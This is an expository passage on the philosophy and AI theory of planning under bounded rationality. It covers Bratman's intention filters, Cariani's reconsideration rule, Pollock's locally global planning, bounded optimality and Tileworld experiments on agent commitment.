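A perfect override would trigger exactly when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change of plan. Bratman and colleagues point out that the agent could then adopt the new option as soon as the override triggered, without deliberating. If such an override took little computation, lengthy deliberation would be unnecessary. So where choosing well does take a lot of computation, an override that uses little must get some cases wrong.

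Whether this argument holds depends on the task. Cariani accepts that an agent doesn't need two layers if it has enough computing power to deliberate about everything. He doubts that this is true for open-ended activities, such as deciding when to change the subject in a conversation or how to finish a half-written script. More computing power makes some filters redundant, but it also lets an agent take on larger problems.

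### Cariani's rule for reconsidering

Bratman and colleagues don't say which conditions should trigger the override. One possible trigger is that an alternative seems much more desirable overall than what the agent intends to do. Cariani objects that working out how desirable something is overall is the purpose of deliberation, so this test would take about as much effort as the deliberation it is meant to avoid.

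In 2024, he proposed using only the "known determinants" of desirability. A determinant is a factor that affects how desirable an option is, such as its price or how far away it is. It is known if the agent has the information already, or can get a reliable estimate for almost nothing. The agent reconsiders when, for at least one known determinant i,

dᵢ(alternative) − dᵢ(current intention) > τᵢ

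Here dᵢ is an option's score on that factor alone, with higher scores for better options, and τᵢ is the threshold for that factor, which can differ from one factor to another. The agent only compares options for the same decision, so it compares a new restaurant with the restaurant it has chosen and not with its choice of train.

Cariani's example is set in Tileworld, a simulated grid in which an agent scores points by pushing tiles into holes. At first there are two holes, one worth 2 points and four squares away, the other worth 5 points and six squares away. The agent has no plan yet, so it deliberates and decides to fill the 5-point hole. Then a 7-point hole appears. Both options are answers to the question of which hole to fill, and the new one is better by 2 points. The agent reconsiders if the threshold for points is 1 and carries on if it is 3.

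Suppose that the threshold is 1 and the new hole is twenty squares away. The agent reconsiders because of the points, only then considers the distance, and may well go back to its original plan. Rosie makes the same kind of mistake when she considers repairing an old tube and then replaces it anyway. The rule also causes the opposite mistake, because an alternative that is a little better in every respect may not pass any single threshold.

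The formula also doesn't distinguish new options from ones the agent has already rejected. The 2-point hole is two squares nearer than the 5-point hole, so if the threshold for distance were 1, the agent would have grounds to reconsider as soon as it had decided. The 1988 design reduces this problem because the opportunity analyzer proposes options in response to changes, and the 2-point hole hasn't changed. An agent using Cariani's rule without such a component would need to remember what it has rejected, or have high enough thresholds.

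Choosing the determinants is also difficult. Cariani imagines an agent that only needs to reach 100 points. It has 99 and is heading for a 3-point hole ten steps away when a 1-point hole appears five steps away. It should probably switch, but the new hole is worth less, and the difference in distance may be below the threshold. He suggests treating the goal of reaching 100 as another determinant. This works if someone thought of it beforehand, but a list that covered every such case would start to look like the full evaluation the rule is supposed to avoid.

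The rule still improves on comparing overall desirability, because it explains how the override can take less effort than deliberation. Cariani leaves it to future simulations to test whether the rule leads to better decisions than simpler rules do.

### Whether plans have any authority of their own

The argument so far is that keeping to plans is a good policy. A critic can ask why an agent should follow the policy when she can see that it gives the wrong answer. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart asked the same question of rule utilitarians, who justify moral rules by their good consequences. If someone accepts a rule against breaking promises only because of its consequences, and knows that breaking this promise would have better consequences, then keeping the promise looks like what Smart called "superstitious rule-worship".

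Bratman replies that if it is obvious to an agent that she would do better to reconsider, even allowing for the cost, she must reconsider, unless she has some special reason to distrust her judgment. Her habits of reconsideration govern only cases where this isn't obvious. He rejects Edward McClennen's more demanding view that a good enough policy can require her to carry out a plan she clearly sees no further point in.

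Bratman suggests that a designer of artificial agents is in a different position. The designer wants a system that does well in the long run, and can build in whatever habits achieve that, even if they sometimes lead the system to ignore an obvious improvement. No one person then has to accept the policy because of its consequences while also resisting an argument from consequences for departing from it in a particular case.

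Other philosophers doubt that the demands on plans have any authority, even in ordinary cases. Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, traces this challenge to Hugh McCann and says that Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny developed it further. Raz called instrumental rationality a myth, and Kolodny said the same of practical consistency. They deny that there is a reason to have coherent plans as such, beyond the reasons people have to take the means to worthwhile ends.

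Suppose that the traveller intends to visit her sick father but doesn't buy a ticket. She has made a mistake, but her reasons for seeing him explain it, since they are also reasons for getting there. If she intends to do something worthless and doesn't take the means, she has no reason to take them and would do best to drop the aim. Adding that her plans are incoherent doesn't help in either case. Kolodny has called a concern with coherence for its own sake a concern with "psychic tidiness".

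The dispute is sharper when two intentions conflict but neither is wrong on its own. Suppose the musical and the concert are equally good, and the traveller intends to go to both, although she knows she can't. A defender of plan norms can say that she is irrational because her plans conflict. A sceptic can say that she is likely to waste money on a ticket, which is an ordinary reason to give up one of the intentions. But if both events are free and she has made no arrangements, the sceptic has to say either that she has done nothing wrong or that her mistake lies in her beliefs about what she will do.

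Some philosophers take this second route and reduce the demands on plans to demands on beliefs. They start from Gilbert Harman's observation that people who intend to do something normally think they will do it. An agent who intends an end, and knows that she won't take the only means to it, would then have contradictory beliefs. According to Millgram's review of Bratman's 2018 essay collection, *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Bratman replies that people can be wrong about what they intend, so an agent's beliefs can be consistent while her plans are not, and she still seems irrational.

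To answer Raz and Kolodny, Bratman adds a second justification to the pragmatic one. He accepts that the general usefulness of planning doesn't fully explain why an agent should meet its demands in a particular case, but he argues that these demands also track the conditions under which a planning agent governs her own life. If the traveller intends to go to both events, there is no answer to where she stands on how to spend the evening. If she intends to visit her father but won't do anything to get there, where she stands on the visit is equally unclear. Self-governance over time also requires her plans at different times to fit together, so she has some reason to continue with what she has started, which Bratman calls a "modest" conservatism about plans. On this account, an agent who has reason to govern herself has a reason to meet the demands every time they apply.

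Millgram objects that if planning matters because it is a means to self-governance, or even part of it, Bratman is relying on means–end reasoning, which is what his opponents question. If Bratman instead appeals to the value of self-governance, he needs an argument for that value, and Millgram doesn't find one in the essays. Millgram also doubts that most people care very much about self-governance, since they have children, take jobs that leave them at the mercy of their employers, and use their phones to rearrange lunch at the last minute.

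His best example is a battalion commander who acts on orders. She isn't governing her own life, but if she adopts an objective and fails to arrange the necessary means, she seems to go wrong in the same way a self-governing person would. An explanation that applies only to people who care about self-governance therefore looks too narrow. Millgram prefers a different version of Bratman's argument, in which a planning agent has to be reasonably coherent before there is any fact about what she has concluded. That version would cover the commander, but Bratman is wary of arguments of this form because he thinks something can be an agent without being a planning agent.

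The dispute about authority matters less for predicting what a limited agent will do than for deciding whether to criticize it. An engineer can give Rosie a habit of keeping to her plans because it works, without showing that she would be irrational to lack it. The dispute matters more for prediction if the agent can examine and rewrite its own habits, as Omohundro expects advanced systems to do. Such an agent could have both the designer's reason to adopt a policy and the individual's reason to make an exception to it. If it followed Bratman's restricted view, it would keep to its plans when it couldn't easily tell whether reconsidering was worthwhile, and reconsider them when it obviously was.

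## Pollock's case that agents should evaluate plans, not single acts

Bratman's argument for plans starts from limits on time and computation. The philosopher John Pollock agrees that limited agents need plans, but he also objects that classical expected-utility theory has an agent choose actions one at a time, each for its own expected utility. He argues in *Against Optimality* (2006) that an agent should choose between plans, and that single actions are rational because they belong to a rationally chosen plan. He wanted to build machines that work this way, such as a planetary rover that explores largely unknown terrain.

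### What goes wrong with single acts

In an invented case, an agent has two buttons she can press. Pressing only one, whichever it is, has a utility of −1, pressing both has a utility of 10, and pressing neither has a utility of 0. If she evaluates "press the left button" and "press the right button" separately, each scores −1. Doing nothing scores higher than either, so she does nothing and misses the 10.

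This result depends on what "press the left button" includes. Pollock (2003), in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, defines each option as including that the agent does none of the others. Without that stipulation, the expected utility of pressing the left button depends on her credence p that she will press the right button too. It equals 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1, which is positive when p is above 1/11. But pressing the right button is up to her, and she hasn't decided yet. She could raise p by deciding to press both, but then she would be choosing a plan.

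In Pollock's example, an agent has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver with a truck that can safely carry one ton. Both loads fit in the truck, but carrying them together might damage the springs. In the table, which uses invented numbers, delivering the gold is worth 10 and delivering the silver is worth 8. Each trip reduces the total by 1, and the risk to the springs reduces it by 3 on average.

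| What the agent does | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Takes only the gold | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Takes only the silver | 8 − 1 = 7 |
| Takes both on one overloaded trip | 18 − 1 − 3 = 14 |
| Takes the gold on one trip and the silver on another | 18 − 2 = 16 |

If she compares single trips, she overloads the truck, because taking only the gold looks worse than overloading it. Yet taking only the gold is half of the best plan.

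### Putting whole strategies on the list

A defender of expected-utility maximization can reply that the agent had the wrong list of options. If "press both" is on the list, it has the highest expected utility. McDermott (2008), in *Are Plans Necessary?*, considers a version of the theory in which the options are generally plans that extend into the future. Backward induction also helps if the agent presses the buttons one after the other. Once she has pressed the left button, pressing the right one takes her from −1 to 10, so she can foresee that she will press it. Roy (2005), in *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?*, similarly thinks game theory can already handle the plans of ideal agents because it includes the concept of a strategy.

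Taken to its conclusion, this reply requires the agent to choose between what Pollock calls universal plans, which prescribe what to do in every situation for the rest of her existence. He finds it plausible that an agent who had universal plans could compare them by expected utility, but he objects that no real agent could construct one. Even an agent that distinguishes situations by only 300 yes-or-no properties has to plan for 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰. That is more than the number of elementary particles in the universe, which Pollock cites an estimate of 10⁷⁸ for.

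So Pollock's case does depend on computational limits. An agent without them could compare all its strategies and would handle both the buttons and the truck correctly. Scoring acts in isolation is a mistake for any agent, but a limited agent can't correct it in this obvious way.

Another of Pollock's examples illustrates that the number of strategies doesn't settle the matter by itself. A table holds 300 blocks, each with a button that makes a robot arm try to remove it. The player earns $100 for each block removed and pays $2 for each press. Half the blocks are likely to be greasy, and the arm removes a greasy block only one time in ten. The player has 300 turns and can pay $1 between turns to see which blocks are left.

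People quickly find the best plan, which is to press each button once and never look. The first press on a block earns 0.55 × $100 − $2 = $53 on average. A second press would earn only $2.50 and use up a turn. Yet a universal plan for this game would have to cover more than 10⁷⁴⁴ possible states of the player's knowledge, and Pollock found that none of the planning programs he surveyed could solve the game.

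He explains that people only have to consider the states their own plan might lead to. It also helps that all the blocks are alike. So if a problem has the right structure, the best strategy can be easy to find even among an enormous number of others. Pollock therefore also has to claim that a rover's problems don't have enough of this structure, and he thinks it would be preposterous to suppose that they do. That seems right for unknown terrain, but it is a judgment about the world and does not follow from the numbers.

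### Ranking ordinary plans

Ordinary plans, such as a plan to deliver a document, fall between single acts and universal plans. According to Pollock, most researchers who combined planning with decision theory assumed that an agent should adopt the plan with the highest expected utility. He thinks this works only in small, closed problems, because plans differ in scope.

Suppose an office robot has to copy a document and take it to either of two offices. With invented numbers, going to office 1 is worth 5 and going to office 2 is worth 4. Recharging the battery afterward is worth another 6, so going to office 2 and then recharging is worth 10, more than just going to office 1. These two plans compete because nobody needs a second copy. But going to office 1 and then recharging is worth 11, and going to office 2, recharging and running one more useful errand may be worth even more. If the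 robot can adopt a plan only when no competing plan has a higher expected utility, it will probably never adopt any.

The robot can't avoid this problem by sorting its plans into separate sets of competing plans. Pollock says that two plans compete "weakly" if carrying out both is worse than carrying out just one. Suppose a bride wants one borrowed thing and one blue thing, and is considering a borrowed brooch, a borrowed blue scarf and a blue ribbon that she owns. The scarf competes with both the brooch and the ribbon, but the brooch and the ribbon don't compete with each other.

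One objection is that the robot should leave recharging out of the comparison because it has nothing to do with delivering a document. Pollock replies that the plan to make two truck trips also combines two unrelated errands, yet it is the right choice. This is a good reply to a ban on combining unrelated errands, but a weaker one to a rule that both plans must include the same extra errands. Under that rule, office 1 beats office 2 by 1 whether both plans include recharging (11 to 10) or neither does (5 to 4). Pollock's own solution is close to this rule, because he compares small plans against a shared background of everything else the agent intends to do.

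### Why there is no best plan to aim at

Pollock calls this background the agent's "master plan", which combines all the plans the agent has adopted but not yet carried out. If a robot has adopted thirty plans with ten steps each, its master plan has 300 instructions and doesn't address situations outside those thirty plans. Pollock thinks an agent can meaningfully rank master plans by expected utility, since each one includes all the agent's current commitments.

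Pollock gives two reasons why the agent can't just look for the best master plan. First, a master plan with gaps can probably be improved by filling one of them, so there may be no best master plan except a universal one. Second, an agent in a complicated world never finishes reasoning about what might happen, so it wouldn't know if it had found the best master plan, and it has to act in the meantime. It should therefore adopt plans "defeasibly", acting on the best plan it has found so far and replacing it if a better one turns up.

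Getting closer to the best plan can make an agent worse off. Someone who carries out half of the best plan for the two buttons gets −1, when she could have had 0 by doing nothing. This is a problem for defenders of the ideal standard who say that limited agents should still get as close to it as they can. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes this view and compares it to starting physics with models that leave out friction. Pollock, in *Thinking about Acting* (2006), asks instead what he should do "given that I am who I am, with all my actual cognitive limitations".

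### Locally global planning

Pollock's alternative, which he calls locally global planning, has the agent improve its master plan one piece at a time:

1. Start with an empty master plan M, which amounts to doing nothing.
2. Construct a small plan and propose a change C to the master plan. The change may add the new plan, delete old ones, or do both.
3. Estimate how much the change would add, which is EU(M with C) − EU(M). Pollock calls this the marginal expected value of the change.
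4. If the result is positive, make the change. Otherwise, keep M as it is.
5. Go back to step 2.

The loop never ends, and the agent carries out its plans while the loop is running.

The agent usually constructs small plans by starting from a goal and working backwards, asking what would achieve the goal and what would make that possible, until it reaches conditions that already hold. It can also plan for goals it doesn't have yet. For example, someone walking through tiger country may have reason to carry a gun even if no tiger has appeared. Pollock values escaping a tiger at what the escape would be worth if one appeared, multiplied by the probability that one will.

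Step 3 is the hardest because the method in Pollock's 2003 paper scores a conditional plan by averaging over every way its conditions could turn out. A master plan with 300 independent conditions has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, the same number that made universal plans infeasible.

Pollock avoids this calculation by having the agent assume by default that the small plan will add its own expected utility to the master plan. He argues that it is reasonable to treat things as unconnected unless there is a reason to think otherwise. The agent then looks for ways the new plan and the old ones might affect each other, and tries to repair any conflict without replanning everything. Pollock admits that it is not yet known whether a machine can do this search efficiently. If it can't, a master plan small enough to store easily may still be too hard to evaluate.

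### One round with numbers

Pollock describes a delivery robot that must decide where to recharge its battery and whether to do it before or after delivering a package. Suppose its master plan so far is just to deliver the package. This plan has a 0.9 chance of success, is worth 20 if it succeeds, and costs 3, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 20 − 3 = 15. The robot then thinks of recharging at a cheap station across town. A full battery is worth 10 and the trip costs 2, so this plan is worth 8 on its own. By default, the robot expects the two plans together to be worth 23.

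When the agent checks for conflicts, it finds that the order matters. If it recharges first, it will probably be late, and the chance of a successful delivery falls to 0.4. If it delivers first, it has only a 0.8 chance of reaching the charging station before the battery runs out.

| Master plan | Delivery | Recharge | Total | Change from 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver only | 15 | none | 15 | 0 |
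| Recharge, then deliver | 0.4 × 20 − 3 = 5 | 8 | 13 | −2 |
| Deliver, then recharge | 15 | 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 | 21 | +6 |

If a plan leaves the order open, Pollock gives it the expected utility of its worst ordering, which here is 13. The robot should therefore not add the recharging plan as it stands. If the robot also specifies that the delivery comes first, the change adds 6 to the expected utility, so the robot adopts it.

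In the next round, the robot learns of a station beside the delivery address, which it is certain to reach after the delivery. Recharging there costs 3, so the new plan is worth 7. Adding this plan while keeping the old recharging plan would lower the total to 20, because the robot would still drive across town afterwards with a full battery. Deleting the old plan as well raises the total to 22, so the robot makes the swap.

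Pollock distinguishes his view from satisficing, Herbert Simon's idea that an agent should accept any option that reaches a set threshold. A satisficing robot with a threshold of 20 would have settled for 21. Bratman's filter might have kept the second station out of deliberation, but under Pollock's rule the robot should switch for any gain, however small. The rule doesn't account for the time and effort of working out the gain, which can outweigh it, as they would have if Rosie had stopped to compare two similar tubes while important work was waiting.

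### Expected utility without a best plan

This procedure keeps much of expected-utility theory. The robot uses probabilities and utilities to judge every change it considers, and if it has thought of several, the best is the one that adds the most expected utility to the master plan. Each change it makes raises the plan's expected utility, so if its estimates are correct and its information and values stay the same, it will never return to a master plan it has given up. But it has no guarantee that its plan is better than the ones it hasn't considered.

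In *Thinking about Acting*, Pollock also argues that basing an agent's values on its preferences is computationally impossible, and he replaces credences with objective probabilities. He therefore doesn't use the representation theorems, which derive utilities from preferences. His agent calculates with values and probabilities rather than merely choosing as if it did.

### Getting stuck

An agent that only accepts improvements can get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse but a larger one would make them better. In the two-button example, adding either press to an empty master plan changes the total by −1, so an agent that tests one press at a time stays at 0. The default assumption makes this worse by leading her to expect −2 from pressing both.

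Deleting plans can be just as difficult. Suppose the agent with the truck has already adopted the overloaded trip, worth 14. Replacing it with only the gold trip would bring her down to 9, and with only the silver trip, to 7. To reach 16, she has to delete the overloaded trip and add both of the others in a single change.

Pollock's rule allows this, and he discusses the truck to explain why changes may have to involve several plans at once. In his account, though, it "occurs to the agent" that she could make two trips. Under the rule, she should accept the change once she has thought of it, but the rule doesn't help her think of it. She can't test every combination either, because even fifty small plans form about 10¹⁵ different groups.

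Working backwards from goals helps with some of these cases. If the agent knows that the prize of 10 depends on both buttons, she will put both presses into one small plan. Working backwards doesn't help if she doesn't know how the prize works, or if the benefit comes from combining plans that serve separate goals. Pollock says that a complete theory must explain how an agent selects changes to consider, and he offers goal-directed planning only as a tentative sketch. Without such an explanation, the procedure sets no limit on how far an agent's master plan may fall short of one she could have found.

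## Whether planning competes with utility maximization or carries it out

Bratman and Pollock both base their case for plans on the limits of real agents, and a defender of expected utility can accept most of what they say about those limits. If thinking takes time and most new options aren't worth thinking about, an agent who wants to maximize expected utility should settle some questions early and leave them settled. On this view, planning is a good way for an agent with limited computing power to maximize expected utility, and Bratman's account of it is not a rival theory.

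Whether this reply works depends on what the model is for. Suppose the traveller goes to New York without comparing the musical with the concert. Her friends might ask whether she did well, and judge her habit of keeping to her bookings by its expected utility over many weekends. A psychologist might ask how she decided, which involved no such calculation. Someone who only wants to know where she'll be on Saturday would probably learn more from her hotel booking than from her taste in music. Maximization could therefore be the right standard for judging her even if it doesn't describe how she decides or best predict what she does.

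### The best program a machine can run

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), state the reply precisely. They start from the fact that finding the best act takes time. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end will find the right move, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long and so would lose a tournament game on time.

So they apply the maximization to programs instead of acts. Let M be a machine, and let p(E) be the probability that it will face environment E. Running a program l on M in E produces a history, which is the sequence of states the world goes through, and U(l, M, E) is the utility of that history. Then

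V(l, M) = Σ p(E) U(l, M, E)

l_opt = argmax V(l, M), over all programs l that M can run

The argmax is whichever program makes V largest, and a machine that runs this program is boundedly optimal. The formula needs no separate penalty for time spent thinking, because a slow program produces histories in which it acts late.

One of their applications is a mail sorter that has to read the address on each letter before the next letter arrives. In a simplified example, a machine has three procedures for choosing an action. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and their answers are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the first ten seconds, and the machine then acts on the best answer it has finished. Their rule for scoring programs gives these results:

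| Program | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 2-second procedure only | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| 5-second procedure only | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| 7-second procedure only | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| 2-second procedure, then 5-second procedure | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

The 7-second procedure gives the best answers, but a machine that relied on it would do worse than one that relied on the 5-second procedure. If the machine knew the deadline would come at eight seconds, it should run the 7-second procedure.

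This definition is favorable to planning agents because Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent. It defines the designer's problem, and the agent doesn't have to contain it or calculate with it. By this standard, Rosie may be right to install the worse tube, since a program with a filter like the one in the 1988 architecture can be bounded-optimal even if it sometimes ignores an act with a higher expected utility. The program only has to do at least as well overall as any other program the machine could run.

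The definition also avoids one of Pollock's problems. He doubted that there is a best master plan short of a universal one, but a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must score highest. Finding that program is hard, however. For chess on a computer with eight megabytes of memory, Russell and Subramanian count 2 to the power 2²⁶ possible programs, a number with about 20 million digits, and they don't claim to have found the best one. Pollock's complaint that a limited agent can't work out what to do from ideal standards applies here to the designer.

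The definition doesn't favour plans either. Russell and Subramanian deliberately allow for systems that do the right thing without planning or reasoning. The formula doesn't determine whether the best program for an office robot contains anything like intentions.

Any program is bounded-optimal for some utility function, such as one that gives 1 to the histories the program produces and 0 to all others. Saying that planners carry out maximization is therefore informative only if something other than the program's behavior fixes the utilities, such as the points in a game or the aims a designer has stated.

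### Thinking about whether to think

The agent itself might still maximize expected utility if it also counted the time and effort it spends thinking. The statistician I. J. Good proposed this in 1971 and called it "type II rationality". Reasoning about one's own reasoning in this way is called metareasoning. Rosie would reconsider a repair whenever the expected gain exceeded the time and effort of reconsidering, as it does when five minutes of thought save six on average.

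But if working this out takes Rosie two minutes, she spends seven minutes to gain six and would have done better not to raise the question. She could first consider whether the estimate is worth two minutes, but that also takes time, and so does deciding whether to consider it. Russell and Subramanian add that the higher-level problem is often harder than the original one. To choose the ideal sequence of calculations for a single chess move, a program would have to compare all the sequences it could run before its time was up.

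The regress stops wherever an agent does something without first calculating that it is worth doing. Russell and Subramanian stop it at the design stage, when the designer chooses a program that includes a rule for when to think. Bratman's habits of reconsideration stop it at much the same place. Both accounts therefore let an agent follow a rule without first calculating whether to follow it, and both judge the rule by its consequences. They differ on whether the agent's intentions need norms of their own, but that dispute is not about how the agent should use its time.

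Some researchers have nonetheless built agents that estimate the value of deliberating. Cariani examines one by Schut and colleagues, designed for Tileworld, the grid where agents score points by filling holes. The agent divides its average distance from the squares on the board by the number of new holes it thinks have appeared since it last deliberated. If the result is greater than the distance to its chosen hole, it carries on. With an average distance of 10 and a chosen hole four steps away, it carries on after two new holes, because 10/2 = 5, and reconsiders after three. Cariani objects that the test ignores how much the holes are worth. He also doubts that it counts as metareasoning, because the agent is just running a basic test on its surroundings. If he is right, the useful part of this agent is a filter override.

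### Building intentions out of costs

A more ambitious version of the reply tries to explain what intentions are. Boella (2002), in *Decision Theoretic Planning and the Bounded Rationality of BDI Agents*, constructs them from beliefs, utilities and a rule for when to stop planning. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, and covers the family of designs that grew out of Bratman's theory.)

Boella's planner begins with abstract plans, such as going to New York by train or by car. It can't calculate a plan's exact expected utility until it fills in the details, so it assigns a range. If the train's range is 5 to 9 and the car's is 2 to 4, even the best drive is worse than the worst train journey, so the planner drops the car without looking at any routes. It then compares morning trains with evening trains, and then particular departures. Each round narrows the ranges but takes longer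 than the last, and meanwhile trains leave and seats sell out. Eventually the delay from another round would lose more utility than the added detail would gain. A metareasoning component predicts that point from statistics on earlier problems and stops the planner there, and the unfinished plan becomes the agent's intention.

Bratman had argued that an agent's strongest desire doesn't by itself settle what she will do. Boella answers that the stopping rule is enough to settle it, because the rule blocks the search for a different plan. This explains well why plans are partial. It explains less well what the traveller should do when a rival option turns up without any search, as the concert did. Boella's agent seems to need something like an override for such cases.

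Calling this agent an expected-utility maximizer is also not quite accurate. The ranges come without probabilities, so the agent has no expected utility to maximize when it adopts a partial plan. Boella has it weigh the top of each range against the bottom, with a weight that reflects its dislike of uncertainty. This is a sensible way to choose, but it doesn't come from expected-utility theory.

### Options in reinforcement learning

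In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards which actions to take. Researchers usually model its problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards the system receives. A policy assigns an action to every state, and the problem is defined as finding the policy that maximizes expected total reward.

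Even so, researchers often have the system commit to stretches of behaviour. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced a standard way to do this in 1999, calling the stretches "options". An option in their sense has three parts: the states in which the agent can begin it, a policy to follow while it lasts, and a probability of stopping in each state. For example, a robot can begin the option "go to the door" anywhere in the room, then heads for the door and stops when it arrives. A twenty-step walk with four directions to choose from at each step has about a trillion possible sequences, but a robot with an option for each of four doors only has to choose among the four.

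The agent values an option by the rewards it expects while the option runs, plus the expected value of the state in which it ends. Options are therefore a clear case of plan-like behaviour that serves maximization. But Sutton and colleagues also proved that an agent that knows the values exactly and abandons an option whenever switching would be better never does worse than one that always finishes, and does better if such occasions can arise. This result counts against commitment, but the proof leaves out the computation needed to check at every step. When that computation is counted, letting the option run can be the better policy, so whether commitment or flexibility is better depends on how much computation checking takes.

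Options also do less than intentions. The agent in this model runs one option at a time, and an option has no effect until it starts. By contrast, the traveller's intention to be in New York next month already stops her from agreeing to a party in Washington that weekend.

*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, an anonymized abstract of about two pages for a June 2026 conference, uses reinforcement learning to argue directly against Bratman. It defines planning as using a model of the environment to simulate the outcomes of future decisions. In multi-stage experiments, people's first choices reflect which later choices will probably be open to them and how valuable those choices are, which suggests that people simulate in this way. If such simulation is both planning and deliberation, then forming an intention doesn't end deliberation before planning begins, and people select ends and means together.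 The abstract offers no new data, and the experiments it relies on concern how people compare options before they choose. Bratman could accept that people deliberate by simulation and still hold that they mostly stop deliberating once they have decided.

### Translating between intentions and policies

*On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, by Simari and Parsons, formally connects the two models by showing how to turn a set of intentions into a policy for a Markov decision process, and how to extract intentions from a policy. In Tileworld, this could work roughly as follows. An observer traces a policy from the agent's present square to the hole it leads to, and describes the agent as intending to fill that hole. In the other direction, an intention to fill a hole by a certain path determines what to do on each square of the path. Simari and Parsons consider their mappings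 to be of theoretical and not practical value.

The size of the problem makes a large difference in practice. In a simplified Tileworld where the agent fills a hole by walking onto it, a state consists of the agent's position and a list of which squares have holes. A board of 4 by 4 squares has 16 × 2¹⁶ states, or about a million, and a board of 10 by 10 has about 10³². In Simari and Parsons's *Markov Decision Processes and the Belief-Desire-Intention Model* (2011), the decision-process agent consistently did better than the intention-based agent in small versions of Tileworld, but it lost that consistent lead in large ones, where it could not solve its problem exactly. The maximizer's reply predicts this result. Commitment only hurts performance when a machine can compute the best policy, but the intention-based design is a serious competitor to other approximations when it can't.

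A translation between behaviours also depends on which alternatives the agent had. In *Commitment-Based Decision Making for Bounded Agents*, Roy models a plan as a filter that limits the agent to considering lotteries with at least some fixed probability of a prize she intends to get. The traveller might consider only weekends that give her at least a 0.9 chance of seeing a musical. Roy says that such a filter violates the Continuity axiom unless the threshold is zero.

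This looks too pessimistic about the weekends she still considers. She ranks them by the same utilities as before, and a mixture of two weekends that each have at least a 0.9 chance of a musical also has at least that chance, so she is an ordinary maximizer on a shorter list. But to an observer who assumes that she considered everything, she appears to rank every excluded weekend below every weekend on her list. If an excellent weekend has exactly a 0.9 chance of a musical, mixing in even the smallest chance of a weekend with no musical takes it below the threshold, so it drops from near the top of her apparent ranking to the bottom. Continuity rules out such jumps. Roy considers putting all the excluded lotteries at the bottom but rejects the idea for a different reason, that an agent who had to rank them all would save no effort.

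Observers can also attribute intentions to a system without looking inside it. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes measures of how intentional an agent's behaviour is in a Markov decision process, to help assign responsibility when an autonomous system causes harm. An observer can therefore describe a planner as if she had utilities, or a policy as if it had intentions, but these descriptions don't show how either one selects actions.

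### Committed and cautious agents in Tileworld

If commitment is a tool for maximizing, it should raise an agent's score, and by more in some environments than in others. Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, built their simulation to test this. Holes and obstacles appear and disappear while the agent is thinking or moving, at rates the experimenter sets. The agent uses the 1988 architecture, and in the more sophisticated of its two versions, it deliberates by giving each hole h the value

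score(h) / (distance from agent to h + Σ 2 × distance from h to tile i)

where the sum covers the tiles needed to fill the hole. With invented numbers, a 6-point hole four squares away that needs one tile from the next square gets 6/(4 + 2) = 1. A 10-point hole twelve squares away that needs a tile from four squares off gets 10/(12 + 8) = 0.5, so the agent prefers the smaller prize. The override ignores all this and looks only at scores. It triggers when a new hole beats the current one by more than a set number of points, and the experimenter can make the agent more cautious by lowering that number, even below zero. The agent therefore does something like a utility calculation when it deliberates, and something much cruder when it decides whether to.

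Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simpler version of Tileworld, with a clock instead of the override to trigger reconsideration. Their cautious agent reconsidered at every tick, their bold agent only when it had finished its current plan, and a third kind after a fixed number of ticks. The bold agents did best in slowly changing worlds, because they wasted no time reopening settled questions, and the cautious agents did best in very fast-changing ones.

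Martha Pollack, who had helped design the 1988 architecture (and is not the John Pollock of locally global planning), then ran a larger study with the original kind of filter. The agent in the first Tileworld had little to deliberate about, so she added fuel that could run out, stockpiles to build, and tiles that earned more points in holes of the same shape. *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* reports 7,854 trials of 80,000 clock ticks each, with 51 trials for every combination of 14 levels of commitment and 11 rates of change.

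More committed agents tended to score higher, though the effect levelled off at both extremes. The most committed agent had the higher average score at every rate of change. The gap was modest but was statistically significant at nine of the eleven rates. The t-statistic, which measures the gap relative to the random variation between trials, rose from 1.1 in the slowest world to 7.0 at a rate of 20, then fell to 0.7 at the fastest rate of 60. In the slowest world, scores varied too much to show a clear difference, partly because an agent sometimes had time to complete every task. In the fastest, both agents failed at nearly every task.

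Pollack explains the peak by two effects of filtering that both grow as the world speeds up. Filtering helps more because more options arrive and the agent has less time to think about them. But the agent also completes a smaller share of its tasks, so filtering out a good option does more harm. Beyond some point, the harm grows faster than the benefit.

The two studies seem to disagree about very fast worlds, where Kinny and Georgeff found that cautious agents did better and Pollack found no rate of change at which commitment hurt performance. The difference may arise because Pollack's strongly committed agents had an override that let them respond to an exceptional hole, whereas Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents reconsidered on a fixed schedule and finished their plans regardless of what had changed. This explanation is a guess, because the worlds differed in other ways too, but it fits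 Cariani's view that policies based on what has changed should do better than policies based on elapsed time.

These results support the maximizer's reply about the standard for evaluating agents, since the experimenters judged every agent by its points, and commitment counted as useful because it raised them. They don't show that any of the agents was bounded-optimal. Each study compared a few settings of one design in a deliberately simple world, and a quite different program might have scored higher than all of them.

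### People who stick to a destination

Studying people can test whether agents form intentions without being told to plan, which studying designed agents can't. In *Intention beyond Desire*, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had people play simple navigation games with two equally desirable destinations, and compared their moves with those of models that maximize reward without forming intentions.

In one game, an unexpected drift pushed players off course, so their original destination was no longer the better choice. People tended to keep heading there, while a reward maximizer would switch. People also tended to choose paths that committed them to a single destination over paths that kept both open, and they committed to a distant goal before reaching a nearer one. Cheng and colleagues found these patterns in people but not in the models, and conclude that intention is a mental state distinct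 from desire.

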